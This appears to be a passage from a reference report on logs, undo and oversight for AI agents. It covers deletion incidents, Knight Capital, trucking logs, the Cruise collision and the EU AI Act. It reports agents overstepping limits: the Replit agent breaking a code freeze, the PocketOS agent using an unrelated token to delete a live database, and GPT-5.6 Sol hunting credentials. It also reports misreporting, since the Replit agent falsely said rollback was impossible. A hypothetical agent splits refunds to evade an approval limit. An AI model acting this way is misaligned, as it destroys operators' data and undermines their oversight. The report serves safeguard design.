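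### Does undo make people careless?

A crash can't be undone, so Waymo depends on preventing crashes and stopping safely. Its cars are in one injury crash per 1.5 million miles. Coding agents make mistakes far more often, but people still use them. A programmer can accept an agent that needs correcting one time in 30 because restoring a file usually takes seconds, but a passenger wouldn't accept that rate from a driverless taxi. Anthropic adds that software is easier to test and review than work in law, medicine or finance, where users may be slower to trust an agent.

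People who expect to be able to reverse any mistake may become careless, giving an agent more freedom and checking its work less. Anthropic's reviewer already lets the agent edit files inside a project without review, partly because users can inspect those edits through version control software such as Git.

Whether this kind of relaxation does harm depends on how well undo works. In the earlier example of a company whose agent edits customer records, repairing an error costs $500 and an unrepaired error costs $100,000. If staff repair 90% of errors in time, the average error costs $10,450, so errors would have to become 9.6 times as common to cancel out the benefit of undo. If staff repair only 30% in time, the average error costs $70,150, and a 43% increase in errors would cancel out the benefit. Carelessness can both increase the number of errors and reduce the share that staff repair,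 because people who check less allow more errors and notice fewer of them before the undo window closes.

The evidence from deployed agents doesn't settle whether being able to undo actions makes people careless. Experienced Claude Code users approve fewer steps individually, as that worry predicts, but they also interrupt more often. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands more readily as the prompts accumulated, which suggests that repetition can make people careless even if undo plays no part. Drivers can't undo a crash, yet some still speed or fall asleep at the wheel, so the lack of an undo button doesn't reliably make people careful.

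The more serious risk is that habits formed on reversible work carry over to irreversible work. A user who has safely ignored 496 edits in a 500-call job may also ignore the four calls that send emails or delete the only copy of something. Researchers could test this by giving undo to a random half of a group of users and comparing how carefully each half checks the irreversible actions. Until then, an operator can limit the risk by relaxing checks only where undo has been shown to work. Version control, for example, can't restore edits that the user never saved to it, so Anthropic's reviewer checks whether a project contains such edits before it allows a command that could discard them.

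## Case reports: deleted databases and a trading failure

Case reports describe how particular losses came about in more detail than statistics on deployed agents do, but they don't give rates. A detailed account of one incident can show which safeguards were missing, and it can disprove a claim that such an incident is impossible.

Case reports can't show how often undo fails, though, because people seldom write up a loss they quickly reversed. Suppose agents wrongly delete 1,000 databases and folders. The owners restore 950 of them within minutes and tell nobody. The owners of the other 50 can't restore them, and 20 of those owners write posts about it. Someone who reads all 20 posts will find that undo failed every time, although it worked in 95% of cases.

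Another weakness of first accounts is that owners often write them while the data is still missing. Several of the owners below later got their data back.

### Replit: the agent was wrong about the undo

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from Replit. According to Fortune, which drew on Lemkin's posts, the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. It did this during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the live system. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent answered that it had run unauthorised commands, panicked when queries came back empty, and broken an instruction to wait for human approval.

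The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. That was false, or at least far too pessimistic, because Lemkin recovered the data himself. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known what the recovery options were. If he had believed the agent, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records that he could have restored, or let the backups expire and made the loss permanent. This is a good reason to check the backups directly instead of asking the agent about them.

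Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced three changes: automatic separation of development and live databases, improved rollback, and a mode in which the agent can plan but not act. The separation matters most here because it doesn't depend on the agent behaving well. By Masad's account, an agent working in development had deleted live data. With the databases separated, the same command would have destroyed only test records.

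A more capable model might have respected the freeze, since newer models broke fewer rules in the tests described earlier. But the freeze worked only if the agent obeyed it. A better log would have come too late to stop the deletion, though a list of available backups, kept outside the agent, could have shown at once that the agent's answer was false. Lemkin told Fortune that with hindsight "the same things would have happened", but that he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage.

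### PocketOS: nine seconds to delete, three days to recover

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use for bookings, payments and tracking their vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted its live database. The founder published an account about 30 hours later: Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, names the agent as Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's flagship model. The database was on Railway, a company that rents out computing and storage. Crane's account gives this sequence:

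1. The agent was doing a routine job in the staging environment, a separate copy of the system for testing, when it met a credential mismatch. The login details it had did not match the ones the system expected.
2. It decided to fix the mismatch by deleting a volume, which is a virtual disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a token, a string of characters that works like a password for programs, and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains.
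4. It sent Railway one request to delete a volume. It later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging.
5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the live volume, and the backups stored with it disappeared from view. The deletion took nine seconds.

The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, rental firms no longer had any record of the customers who arrived to collect cars. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data.

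Railway recovered the data, according to Crane's update of 27 April, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Abdelwahab's account for Railway, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the customer got everything back and explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" at another site in case a data centre fails. Crane's first report was wrong about what still existed because the request had made the ordinary backups look unavailable to the customer, and he reported what he could see. PocketOS kept its three months of bookings but lost about three days and a great deal of labour, and its customers had a chaotic weekend.

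### Why Railway's existing delay did not help

Railway already had an undo window for deleted volumes, which Abdelwahab describes in *How We Oops-Proofed Infrastructure Deletion on Railway*. The system marks the volume with a deletion time 48 hours ahead, emails the administrators, and destroys the data at that time unless somebody cancels. But the code delays a deletion only if the request specifies a delay and identifies the user and the change. Otherwise it deletes the volume immediately.

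Railway waited two days before carrying out deletions made from its dashboard, the web page where people manage their systems, which gave them time to reconsider. It carried out deletions sent by a program through the API immediately. Abdelwahab explains that build and deployment scripts had long relied on the API working this way. Deletions by agents using the API therefore had no delay, even though agents act much faster than people and are less likely to have anybody watching.

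Another customer had already lost a database through the same gap. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's support forum, describes how the customer tried to fix a conflict between two volumes on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, and deleted the wrong one with the same API command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, that the API "bypasses this safeguard", and that the documentation warned of this. The post mentions no AI agent, so the hazard did not depend on one. If Railway had extended its 48-hour delay to the API after that report, Crane could have cancelled the PocketOS deletion, since he contacted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes.

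A better way to undo the deletion would almost certainly have changed the outcome. In the earlier formula for expected loss, it would have raised the chance of a repair in time to nearly one. The deletion took nine seconds, so nobody could have read even a better log fast enough to stop it.

The effect of a more capable model is harder to judge. Crane stresses that he was already using the best model he could buy, with explicit safety rules. A later model might have checked which environment the volume belonged to, or asked, but a weaker one might never have found the token and would then have reported the mismatch and stopped. As in the incident where GPT-5.6 Sol searched for credentials to keep a job running, the agent's ability to get past an obstacle made the damage possible.

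After the deletion, the agent wrote a list of rules it said it had broken, which Crane calls a confession. Like any explanation a model gives afterwards, the list is weak evidence of why the agent acted. One of the rules forbade guessing, which covers the case. The other forbade destructive Git commands unless the user asked for them, but deleting a volume is not a Git command. Crane concludes that such rules are only advice to the model and that the token system and the API have to enforce the limits.

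Crane wrote that Railway offered no way to restrict a token, so every token could do everything. Abdelwahab replied for Railway that customers could restrict a token to one workspace, project or environment, but conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the right choice obvious. A token restricted to staging could not have harmed the live database. But Crane wanted to manage domains for his services, so he may have needed a token that worked on the live system. Apart from a sign-in scheme for outside apps, the restrictions Abdelwahab lists limit where a token works, not what it can do there. Crane's demand for a token that could only change domains was therefore reasonable.

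### What Railway repaired, and what it didn't

Railway changed the API so that its deletions also wait 48 hours, and it now delays backup deletions too. It also promised to make the scope of each token clearer. The delay appears to work as intended, although it confused at least one customer, who saw deleted volumes still on the list, concluded that the deletions had failed, and repeated them (meirelon, *Detached volumes can't be deleted*). An agent could make the same mistake, so the reply to a deletion request should show that the deletion is pending and when it will happen.

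The new window covers only deletions that go through Railway. A later forum post by docrocket-mad, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, describes a command run in the database itself, which erased its tables but left the volume intact. The business lost its bookings, customer details and financial records, and asked for the same data recovery that PocketOS had received. It was told that Railway could not reverse individual commands inside a database unless the customer had made backups. The customer was by then trying to reconstruct the data from the database's own log of changes, and complained that Railway's article on PocketOS had implied broader protection.

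Other customers could not count on a recovery like PocketOS's, either. In shkumbin's *Project deletion recovery / data restoration request*, a user who had deleted a project about two and a half months earlier asked Railway to search its disaster backups. Railway refused. According to its support system, those tools were for catastrophic failures of Railway's own platform, not for reversing users' actions, and an employee confirmed that the limit was two days. Crane's data survived because Railway had kept a copy for another purpose and chose to use it.

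### DataTalks.Club: a database restored after 24 hours

Alexey Grigorev runs DataTalks.Club, which teaches free courses on data engineering. In February 2026 he was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS* that he decided to put this site in the same setup as the course platform, which would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The agent advised him to keep them separate, but he overruled it.

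The setup used Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud systems to match a written description. Terraform keeps a "state file" that lists everything it manages. Grigorev had changed computers and left this file on the old one, so Terraform treated the existing systems as missing and began to create duplicates. He stopped it and asked the agent to remove only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he fetched the state file from the old computer and gave the agent access to it.

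The agent replaced the new file with the old one, and Grigorev did not notice. It then said it would run "terraform destroy", a command that removes everything listed in the file, because this would be cleaner than deleting the duplicates one by one. Because the old file was in place, the command removed the course platform instead of the duplicates. The loss included a database with two and a half years of homework and projects, along with the automated snapshots.

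AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see, and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table had 1,943,200 rows. He had bought a support plan to get a faster response, which added about 10% to his bill.

Fortune (2026) mentioned the restoration, but OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Accidentally Deletes 2.5 Years of Website Data* (2026) does not. This entry in a public collection of AI incidents is dated more than a week later and states that Grigorev "lost 2.5 years of data". An AI system wrote the entry's summary. A researcher who used such entries to count permanent data losses would wrongly include this one.

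A more capable agent might have prevented the deletion, because the list of things to be destroyed included a database, a network and servers that were obviously older than the duplicates. But Grigorev had already rejected good advice from the agent, and a better model can't help when the user rejects its advice. He also read the agent's plan, found it logical and missed the error. He might have caught it by reading Terraform's full list of what it would remove, which is a record made before the action. The agent used an option that skips Terraform's request for confirmation.

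Grigorev's repairs were unusually thorough. Some of his backups are now outside Terraform's control, and both Terraform and AWS block deletion of the database until somebody switches the protection off. The state file is now in shared storage. The agent may no longer run commands, so Grigorev reads each plan and runs it himself. Every night, a program tests the latest backup by creating a new database from it, which takes 20 to 30 minutes, and checking that the database can be read. The program then keeps the new database as a spare.

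With a spare ready, he could have reopened the platform in much less than 24 hours. But AWS makes the backup at 2 a.m., and the deletion happened at about 11 p.m., so the spare would have been missing the last 21 hours of homework. More frequent copies would reduce that loss.

### GPT-5.6 and the home folder

In July 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.6, several users reported that it had deleted their files. The investor Matt Shumer lost most of the files in his Mac's home folder during a cleanup task. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a second agent reviewing the work misread the name of the folder it was supposed to delete. it-daily's *Directory Change Triggered Failure* quotes the developer Bruno Lemos, who wrote that the model had deleted his entire production database and that this had never happened to him with any other model.

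OpenAI investigated, and Thibault Sottiaux, who leads its Codex team, published an explanation on 16 July (reproduced in Willison, 2026). On Mac and Linux computers, programs use the name $HOME for the folder that holds a user's documents, settings and projects. The model sometimes tried to make $HOME refer to a temporary folder and later deleted $HOME to clean up. If $HOME still referred to the real folder, this erased the user's files. Sottiaux called this "an honest mistake". The deletions happened mostly when the user had given Codex full access to the computer without a sandbox or automatic review of its actions.

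The explanation fits Shumer's case well but Lemos's less well. A company's production database is not usually in a home folder, so his loss may have had another cause. OpenAI described the number of reports as "a handful" and, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*, called such deletions extremely rare. Without the number of full-access sessions, nobody outside the company can calculate a rate from these reports.

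The problem was not entirely new. *Critical Data Loss Issue in Codex App for Windows* (2026), a user's report from March, describes the older GPT-5.4 deleting files from the desktop and several project folders, also in full-access mode. The cause may have been different, but one developer's experience can't show that earlier models were safe or that GPT-5.6 is dangerous.

Greater skill should make slips such as confusing two folders rarer, yet GPT-5.6 did somewhat worse than the older, less capable GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's own tests of leaving users' work alone. In Shumer's case, a review agent made the slip. Reviewers are meant to reduce risk, but letting one delete files also adds some. A reviewer with read-only access could not have done this damage.

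The owners could have used a log to identify the deleted files, but not to restore them. The deletion command bypasses the computer's bin, so the owners could recover their files only if they had a backup. A sandbox would have been more useful than a log or a backup, since it can prevent an agent from writing outside the project folder even when the agent gets the folder's name wrong. OpenAI followed this reasoning in its response, promising to change its instructions for developers, steer users towards safer permission settings and add safeguards that would also apply in full-access mode.

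### Later reports, including one that didn't involve AI

Similar reports continued through the autumn of 2026. In September, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* covered a developer's claim that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files in 103 seconds, or about 470 a second. The only source was a Reddit post that its author had since removed. Another Codex user, lasertiger, reported in *Told to reboot a server, it destroyed systemd, destroyed containers* that GPT-6 Sol had wrecked a server it was supposed to restart, at a cost of more than $10,000. Both accounts, including the figures, come only from the users, but they suggest that the problem did not end with GPT-5.6.

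A person, not an AI agent, appears to have caused the most widely noticed of these incidents. In October 2026, the Swedish newspaper *Aftonbladet* reported that an AI agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, weeks before its premiere. Its sources said that the production company had given the agent access to its server. Tom's Hardware repeated the claim in its headline, *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release*, but added that the broadcaster, TV4, had investigated and blamed "the human factor" instead of AI. Priestley (2026), in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*, gives more of TV4's account, which is that a person deleted the show, no AI was involved, and a backup failed.

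TV4 has an interest in how the affair looks, but the first version rested on unnamed sources, and the broadcaster had more reason to blame a machine than to invent a human mistake. The case is better evidence about backups than about agents. The raw footage survived, so the editors could cut the season again, but the premiere moved from November into 2027. The story also shows how readily people now blame an agent for a missing file. A collection of incidents that relied on the first reports would include at least one loss that no agent caused.

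### Knight Capital: warnings in the inbox

The best-documented case is older than AI agents. On 1 August 2012, automated software at Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, sent large numbers of unintended orders to the market. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, described what happened in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

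Knight's software split customers' large orders into small ones and sent them to the exchanges. Each order could carry a yes-or-no flag that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. Power Peg needed a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

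In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused Power Peg's flag for a new trading programme. A technician copied the code to only seven of the eight servers. No written procedure required a second person to check the work, and nobody did. When flagged orders reached the eighth server on 1 August, they activated Power Peg, which kept sending small orders because it no longer had a counter to stop it.

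Knight made 4 million trades in about 45 minutes from 212 customer orders. It bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of others it did not own or had not meant to sell. Getting out of these positions cost it more than $460 million. It also paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first case under a rule requiring brokers to control the risks of their market access.

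Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market's opening at 9:30, an internal system at Knight sent staff 97 automatic emails that mentioned the order software and an error, "Power Peg disabled". Nobody acted on these warnings. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff did not usually read them when they arrived. The SEC concluded that connecting these messages to Knight's monitoring could have prevented the event.

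The emails are the clearest example in these cases of an accurate record that arrived in time but prevented nothing. By the removal test, they were overhead that morning, because deleting all 97 would have made no difference. If someone had read them, they could have prevented a loss of more than $460 million.

Once trading began, senior staff noticed that an internal account was filling up with shares, but their monitoring tool did not show the limits, fell behind when trading was heavy, and could not stop orders. No program enforced the account's $2 million limit. If the positions of $6.65 billion had built up at a steady pace, they would have passed that limit in less than a second. An automatic stop would still have left Knight at risk from the shares it had already bought, but the amount would have been tiny by comparison.

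### The rollback that spread the fault

While orders were still going out, Knight's engineers tried to undo the change by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked. But customers' orders still carried the flag, and those servers still had the old Power Peg code, so they began running it too, as the eighth server already was.

The engineers restored an earlier version of the software while Knight was still accepting flagged orders. That version had been harmless before August because no orders used the flag, so Power Peg did nothing. Knight had installed the new code first and then begun accepting flagged orders. To undo these changes safely, it had to reverse them in the opposite order, as in a saga, by stopping the flagged orders before removing the code. Disconnecting the system from the market would have been simpler, but the SEC found that Knight's staff had no clear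 guidance on when to do that.

A faster rollback would only have spread the fault sooner. Rolling back the software also could not have reversed the trades, because each one involved another party.

Greater skill could have helped at one point, the technician's slip. A capable agent asked to compare the eight servers would probably have found the difference, but so would a second technician or a short program. The order software did exactly what its instructions specified and exercised no judgement that could have been improved. A language model in its place might have detected that it was filling the same order thousands of times, if it could see the completed trades. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the orders had been filled but did not pass the information on.

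### The cases side by side

| Case | Was there a rule the agent knew? | Was its authority too wide? | Did undo exist and work? | Did anybody use a record in time? | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit | Yes, a code freeze | Yes, it could change live data from development | Yes, although the agent denied it | No | Access to the data until Lemkin restored it |
| PocketOS | Yes, against guessing; the other rule covered only Git | Yes, the token covered the whole account | The delay did not cover the API; Railway later recovered the data | No | About three days and much manual work |
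| DataTalks.Club | No, but it had advised against a shared setup | Yes, it could destroy live systems | The snapshots went too; AWS restored a hidden copy | No | 24 hours offline and a higher cloud bill |
| GPT-5.6 (Shumer) | Unknown | Yes, full access without a sandbox | Only with a separate backup | No | Most of a home folder, at least at first |
| Knight Capital | Not applicable to a fixed program | Yes, no limit stopped its orders | Rollback made matters worse | No, despite 97 emails | More than $460 million |

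Every case in the table has the same answer in the column on records, partly because of how the cases came to be known. If somebody at Knight had read the first email and fixed the eighth server by 8:15, there would have been no losses or investigation, and the case wouldn't be in the table. The table therefore can't show that logs seldom prevent harm. Knight's emails show only that a correct and timely warning is useless if it goes to people who have no reason to open it.

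The column on authority is also uniform, and selection explains this less easily, because an agent with narrow permissions can still cause a loss worth reporting, for example by sending one disastrous email. But large deletions need wide permissions, so cases chosen for large deletions will always involve wide permissions. In each of the four agent cases, the owner or the platform could have narrowed the permissions without preventing the agent from doing its job.

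Most of the repairs did not change the model. Replit separated its databases, Railway delayed its deletions, and Grigorev took away his agent's right to run commands. This doesn't show that better training would have been useless, because Railway and Grigorev could not retrain the models and repaired what they controlled. OpenAI could retrain its model, but it had not said what all of its added safeguards would be. These repairs also protect against mistakes by people, such as the Railway customer who deleted the wrong volume without using an agent.

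A repair can also be too narrow. In October 2011, ten months before its disaster, Knight lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its trading desks kept using test data after a weekend exercise. It fixed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider whether its other systems could send wrong orders. The SEC criticised it for changes "designed to prevent the exact problem at hand from recurring". Railway's 48-hour delay is also somewhat narrow, since it would have saved PocketOS but not the business that lost its tables to a command inside the database. Grigorev's nightly restore test covers more cases because it can reveal a broken backup before anybody needs it, whether the original is later lost to an agent, a tired engineer or a failed disk. The makers of *The Challenge Sverige* could have benefited from such a test.

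## Where recording is required by law

When a law makes thousands of companies keep better records, researchers can count accidents before and after it takes effect, which gives them evidence that case reports can't. The closest example is an American rule for truck drivers.

### Truck drivers and the electronic log

US law limits truck drivers' hours because tired drivers are dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *The Hours of Service (HOS) Rule for Commercial Truck Drivers* (2020) gives an estimate that up to 20% of bus and large truck crashes involve fatigued drivers. Drivers used to record their hours on paper, which made false entries easy. Since 18 December 2017, nearly all have had to use electronic logging devices, which are harder to manipulate. According to the University of Arkansas' *New Research Questions Benefits of Federally Mandated Truck Monitoring Devices*, the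 government expected this requirement to prevent 1,844 crashes, 562 injuries and 26 deaths a year.

Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) tested this in *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, using four million roadside inspections and all the crashes in federal records from January 2017 to September 2018. Many large carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the rule changed little for them, and the researchers used eight of these carriers as a comparison group. If crashes rose by 10% at small carriers and by 4% at large ones, for example, they would attribute the difference of 6 percentage points to the rule. This assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the rule.

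Drivers obeyed the limits on hours more often. MHL News' *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, the researchers' summary of their earlier analysis, reports the share of inspections that found an intentional violation, such as a false log. Among owner-operators, who mostly run a single truck, that share fell from 10.6% before the rule to 8.0% after it took effect, and to 6.0% once strict enforcement began in April 2018, a drop of 43% overall.

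Over the same period, violations for unsafe driving, such as speeding or following too closely, rose by 26% at single-truck carriers. Weekly crashes rose by 11.6% among owner-operators and fell slightly at the large carriers, though that fall could be due to chance. Scott and colleagues conclude that crashes at small firms did not fall relative to large firms, and may have risen.

Their explanation is that most of these drivers earn more by covering more miles. A driver who can no longer hide extra hours can protect her income by driving faster, and inspectors don't use the device to check her speed. Criminologists call it offence displacement when people commit less of a monitored offence and more of another.

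Other explanations are possible. If freight was booming in 2018, small carriers would have had more trucks on the road, which alone could have raised their crash count. The researchers' conclusion didn't change when they adjusted for freight volumes and newly registered carriers. But they had less than nine months of data from after the rule took effect, and small carriers differ from giant ones in many ways.

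The expected benefit was also small. American trucks are in roughly 150,000 crashes a year serious enough for federal records, so preventing 1,844 would cut the total by about 1%. A comparison like this one could easily miss such a change, so the study is better evidence against a large benefit than against a small one. Years later, FreightWaves' *Federal law designed to make trucking safer may have aggravated worst issues* reported that the government still could not confirm an improvement in safety.

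An earlier study suggests the opposite. In *An observational study of the safety benefits of electronic logging devices*, Hickman, Guo and colleagues compared trucks with and without electronic recorders before the law required them. Trucks with recorders had an 11.7% lower crash rate overall, but only a 5.1% lower rate of crashes that the driver could have prevented. If better-rested drivers were the reason, the difference should have been larger for preventable crashes. Carriers had also chosen whether to install recorders, and careful companies may have been more likely to do so.

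The rule replaced an easily falsified log with one that was harder to falsify, so the study can't show what would happen with no log. The study also tests mainly deterrence, because inspectors read the log only after stopping a truck, which happens infrequently, and nobody uses it to take a tired driver off the road mid-shift.

AI agents aren't paid by the mile, but they can also switch from one offence to another. Suppose an airline requires a clerk's approval for refunds above €200 and trains its agent with rewards for settling complaints quickly. The agent could split a €500 refund into payments of €200, €200 and €100. An auditor who checked the log only for single refunds above the limit would find no violations.

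### When somebody acts on the recording

Results are better when a supervisor watches the recordings and talks to the driver. Hickman and Hanowski (2010), in *Evaluating the Safety Benefits of a Low-Cost Driving Behavior Management System in Commercial Vehicle Operations*, put video recorders in trucks at two American carriers for 17 weeks. The recorder saved a clip whenever the truck braked or swerved sharply. After four weeks without access to the clips, managers began watching them and coaching drivers whose clips showed risky behaviour. A feedback light on the recorder also came into use then. The rate of risky events fell by 37% at one carrier and 52% at the other.

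This nearly isolates the effect of reading the log, because the recorders ran throughout and only the use of the recordings changed. But there was no comparison group, so better weather or quieter roads could explain part of the drop.

*Evaluation of an in-vehicle monitoring system (IVMS) to reduce risky driving behaviors in commercial drivers* (Bell, Taylor and colleagues, 2017) covered 315 vehicles and included a comparison group of drivers who received no feedback. Risky driving did not fall clearly more among drivers who had only a warning light that came on after a harsh manoeuvre than it did in the comparison group. When supervisors also watched the videos with the drivers and coached them, the odds of risky behaviour fell by about half relative to the comparison group.

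Neither study measured crashes, because they were too rare. *Traffic accident reduction by monitoring driver behaviour with in-car data recorders* (Wouters and Bos, 2000) compared accidents among 270 Dutch and Belgian vehicles that had recorders with those among similar vehicles that did not, and estimated that the recorders reduced accidents by about 20%. The drivers knew about the recorders, so some of the effect may have come from deterrence alone.

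Airlines have the most developed system for using routine recordings. In flight data monitoring, software checks the data from every flight and flags events such as a steep descent close to the ground. Analysts look for patterns in these events, and the airline changes its training or procedures. International rules require this monitoring for large airliners, though it is voluntary in the United States. *Efforts to Implement Flight Operational Quality Assurance Programs* (US General Accounting Office, 1997) describes one airline whose pilots exceeded set limits more often on visual approaches than on instrument approaches, which led the airline to reconsider how much training it gave to each.

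An airline could hardly have learned this from accident reports, because nearly all of those flights landed safely. But the evidence that monitoring prevents accidents is mainly examples like this, with no comparison group. Flying became safer over the same decades for many other reasons, including better engines and collision warnings.

The best experiment with flight data concerns fuel. Gosnell, List and Metcalfe (2020, *The Impact of Management Practices on Employee Productivity*) randomly divided 335 Virgin Atlantic captains into groups. Some received monthly reports on how often they had used fuel-saving techniques, and some also received personal targets. Captains with targets used the techniques more often than the comparison group. The comparison group also improved once its members knew that the airline was measuring them, but because every captain was measured, the experiment can't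 show how much of that improvement the measuring caused. Recordings can therefore change what skilled professionals do, but the experiment doesn't show that recordings prevent accidents.

### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, and the taxi pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet.

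The car's cameras recorded all of this. California requires driverless cars to save sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, but the most important footage here showed the seconds after the collision.

Cruise met the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) the next day. According to the DMV, the video it saw ended when the car first stopped, and nobody mentioned the dragging. The DMV learned of it from another agency, asked for the complete recording and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, stating that the cars were not safe for public operation and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

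Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported that staff had tried to play the whole video but that connection problems may have kept officials from seeing the end. More than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, but the staff at the meeting relied on the video to show it instead of describing it themselves. Cruise later paid $1.5 million for submitting incomplete crash reports to the road-safety agency NHTSA and $500,000 in a criminal case over a false report. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

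The timing of the suspension and the accusation of misrepresentation suggest that the full recording changed the DMV's decision. The DMV might eventually have suspended the permits anyway, because it had already asked Cruise to halve its fleet that August after other crashes. A tamper-evident log would have made no difference at the first meeting, since nobody had altered the video, but a duty to hand over the complete recording within a day might have.

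The recording could not help the injured woman, but it helped engineers find the fault. Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond to a collision. It estimated that without the change, a similar collision could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, cars with the fault would have about 3 to 27 such collisions over 271.3 million miles, the driverless distance Waymo's cars had covered by June 2026.

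### What the EU's AI Act requires

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that rank job applicants. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or sells it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it at work. Five of its articles concern recording and reversal.

| Article | What it requires | What it leaves open |
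|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Which events and details to record, for most systems |
| 14 | A person can override or reverse the system's output, and can stop it in a safe state | Whether anyone can reverse the effects of the output |
| 15 | The system is as resilient as possible to errors and faults | Whether to use backup or fail-safe plans, which are one permitted method |
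| 19 | The provider keeps the logs it controls for at least six months | How long to keep backups |
| 26 | The deployer keeps its logs for at least six months, monitors the system, and suspends use if it finds a serious risk | How soon anybody must read the logs |

Article 12, as reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, gives three purposes for the logs. They should help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, help the provider monitor the system after selling it, and help the deployer monitor it in use. These purposes correspond to the uses of a log described earlier, except that the article doesn't mention deterrence.

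The article lists specific log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits. Their logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result. BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping*, an unfinished company compliance guide, mistakenly presents nearly the same list as the minimum for all high-risk systems. A company could carefully follow that list for a hiring agent without recording which applicants the agent rejected, and the log would then be no use for finding errors.

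*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that even a full record of inputs, outputs and tool calls is not enough when people and AI systems work together, because many failures come from how they divide and check the work. Suppose a recruiter approves 200 rejections in four minutes. A log of only the agent's recommendations and the final decisions would make this look like human oversight, but if the log also included the time of each approval, an auditor could see that the recruiter spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each applicant.

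Article 14 comes closest to requiring that actions be reversible, but it covers the system's output, which may be only a score or a recommendation. The recruiter can overrule a low score before the company acts on it. If the agent has already emailed the rejection and the applicant has taken another job, changing the score no longer helps. The Act also sets no minimum period for keeping backups, so a company could keep logs for six months but backups for only two days.

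### Which agents, and from when

None of these high-risk duties apply yet. The rules for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and parts of policing, were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the Act, delayed them to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The amendment leaves the wording of Articles 12, 14, 15, 19 and 26 unchanged, according to the copy in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

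One reason for the delay was that technical standards were late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies had by then published only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. Companies that follow such a standard are presumed to comply with the law, so without one on logging they have to interpret Article 12 themselves.

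The rules cover a system that is on the market before the new dates only if its design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling a hiring agent in November 2027 and never redesigns it could therefore stay outside the rules indefinitely. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of design changes.

Most of the agents in this reference are not obviously high-risk. The Act doesn't list changing airline bookings or general programming as high-risk uses, so it would probably not have required logs from the agents that deleted the databases of PocketOS and DataTalks.Club. However, under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose agent would count as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost any task and does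 not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding these uses in a single sentence in the terms of service would not be enough if the advertising showed the agent sorting job applications.

Under the guidelines, linked agents would also be assessed together, according to the law firm Arthur Cox. If one agent collects applications, another ranks them and a third sends rejections, the company couldn't avoid the rules by arguing that each does only a small part of the job. The guidelines are a draft and will not bind the courts even when final.

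The 2026 changes moved machinery, including robots, out of the Act's full high-risk rules. The Commission must write equivalent requirements, including the duty to keep logs, into the rules made under the EU's machinery law (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*).

### Is a log or an undo a safety function?

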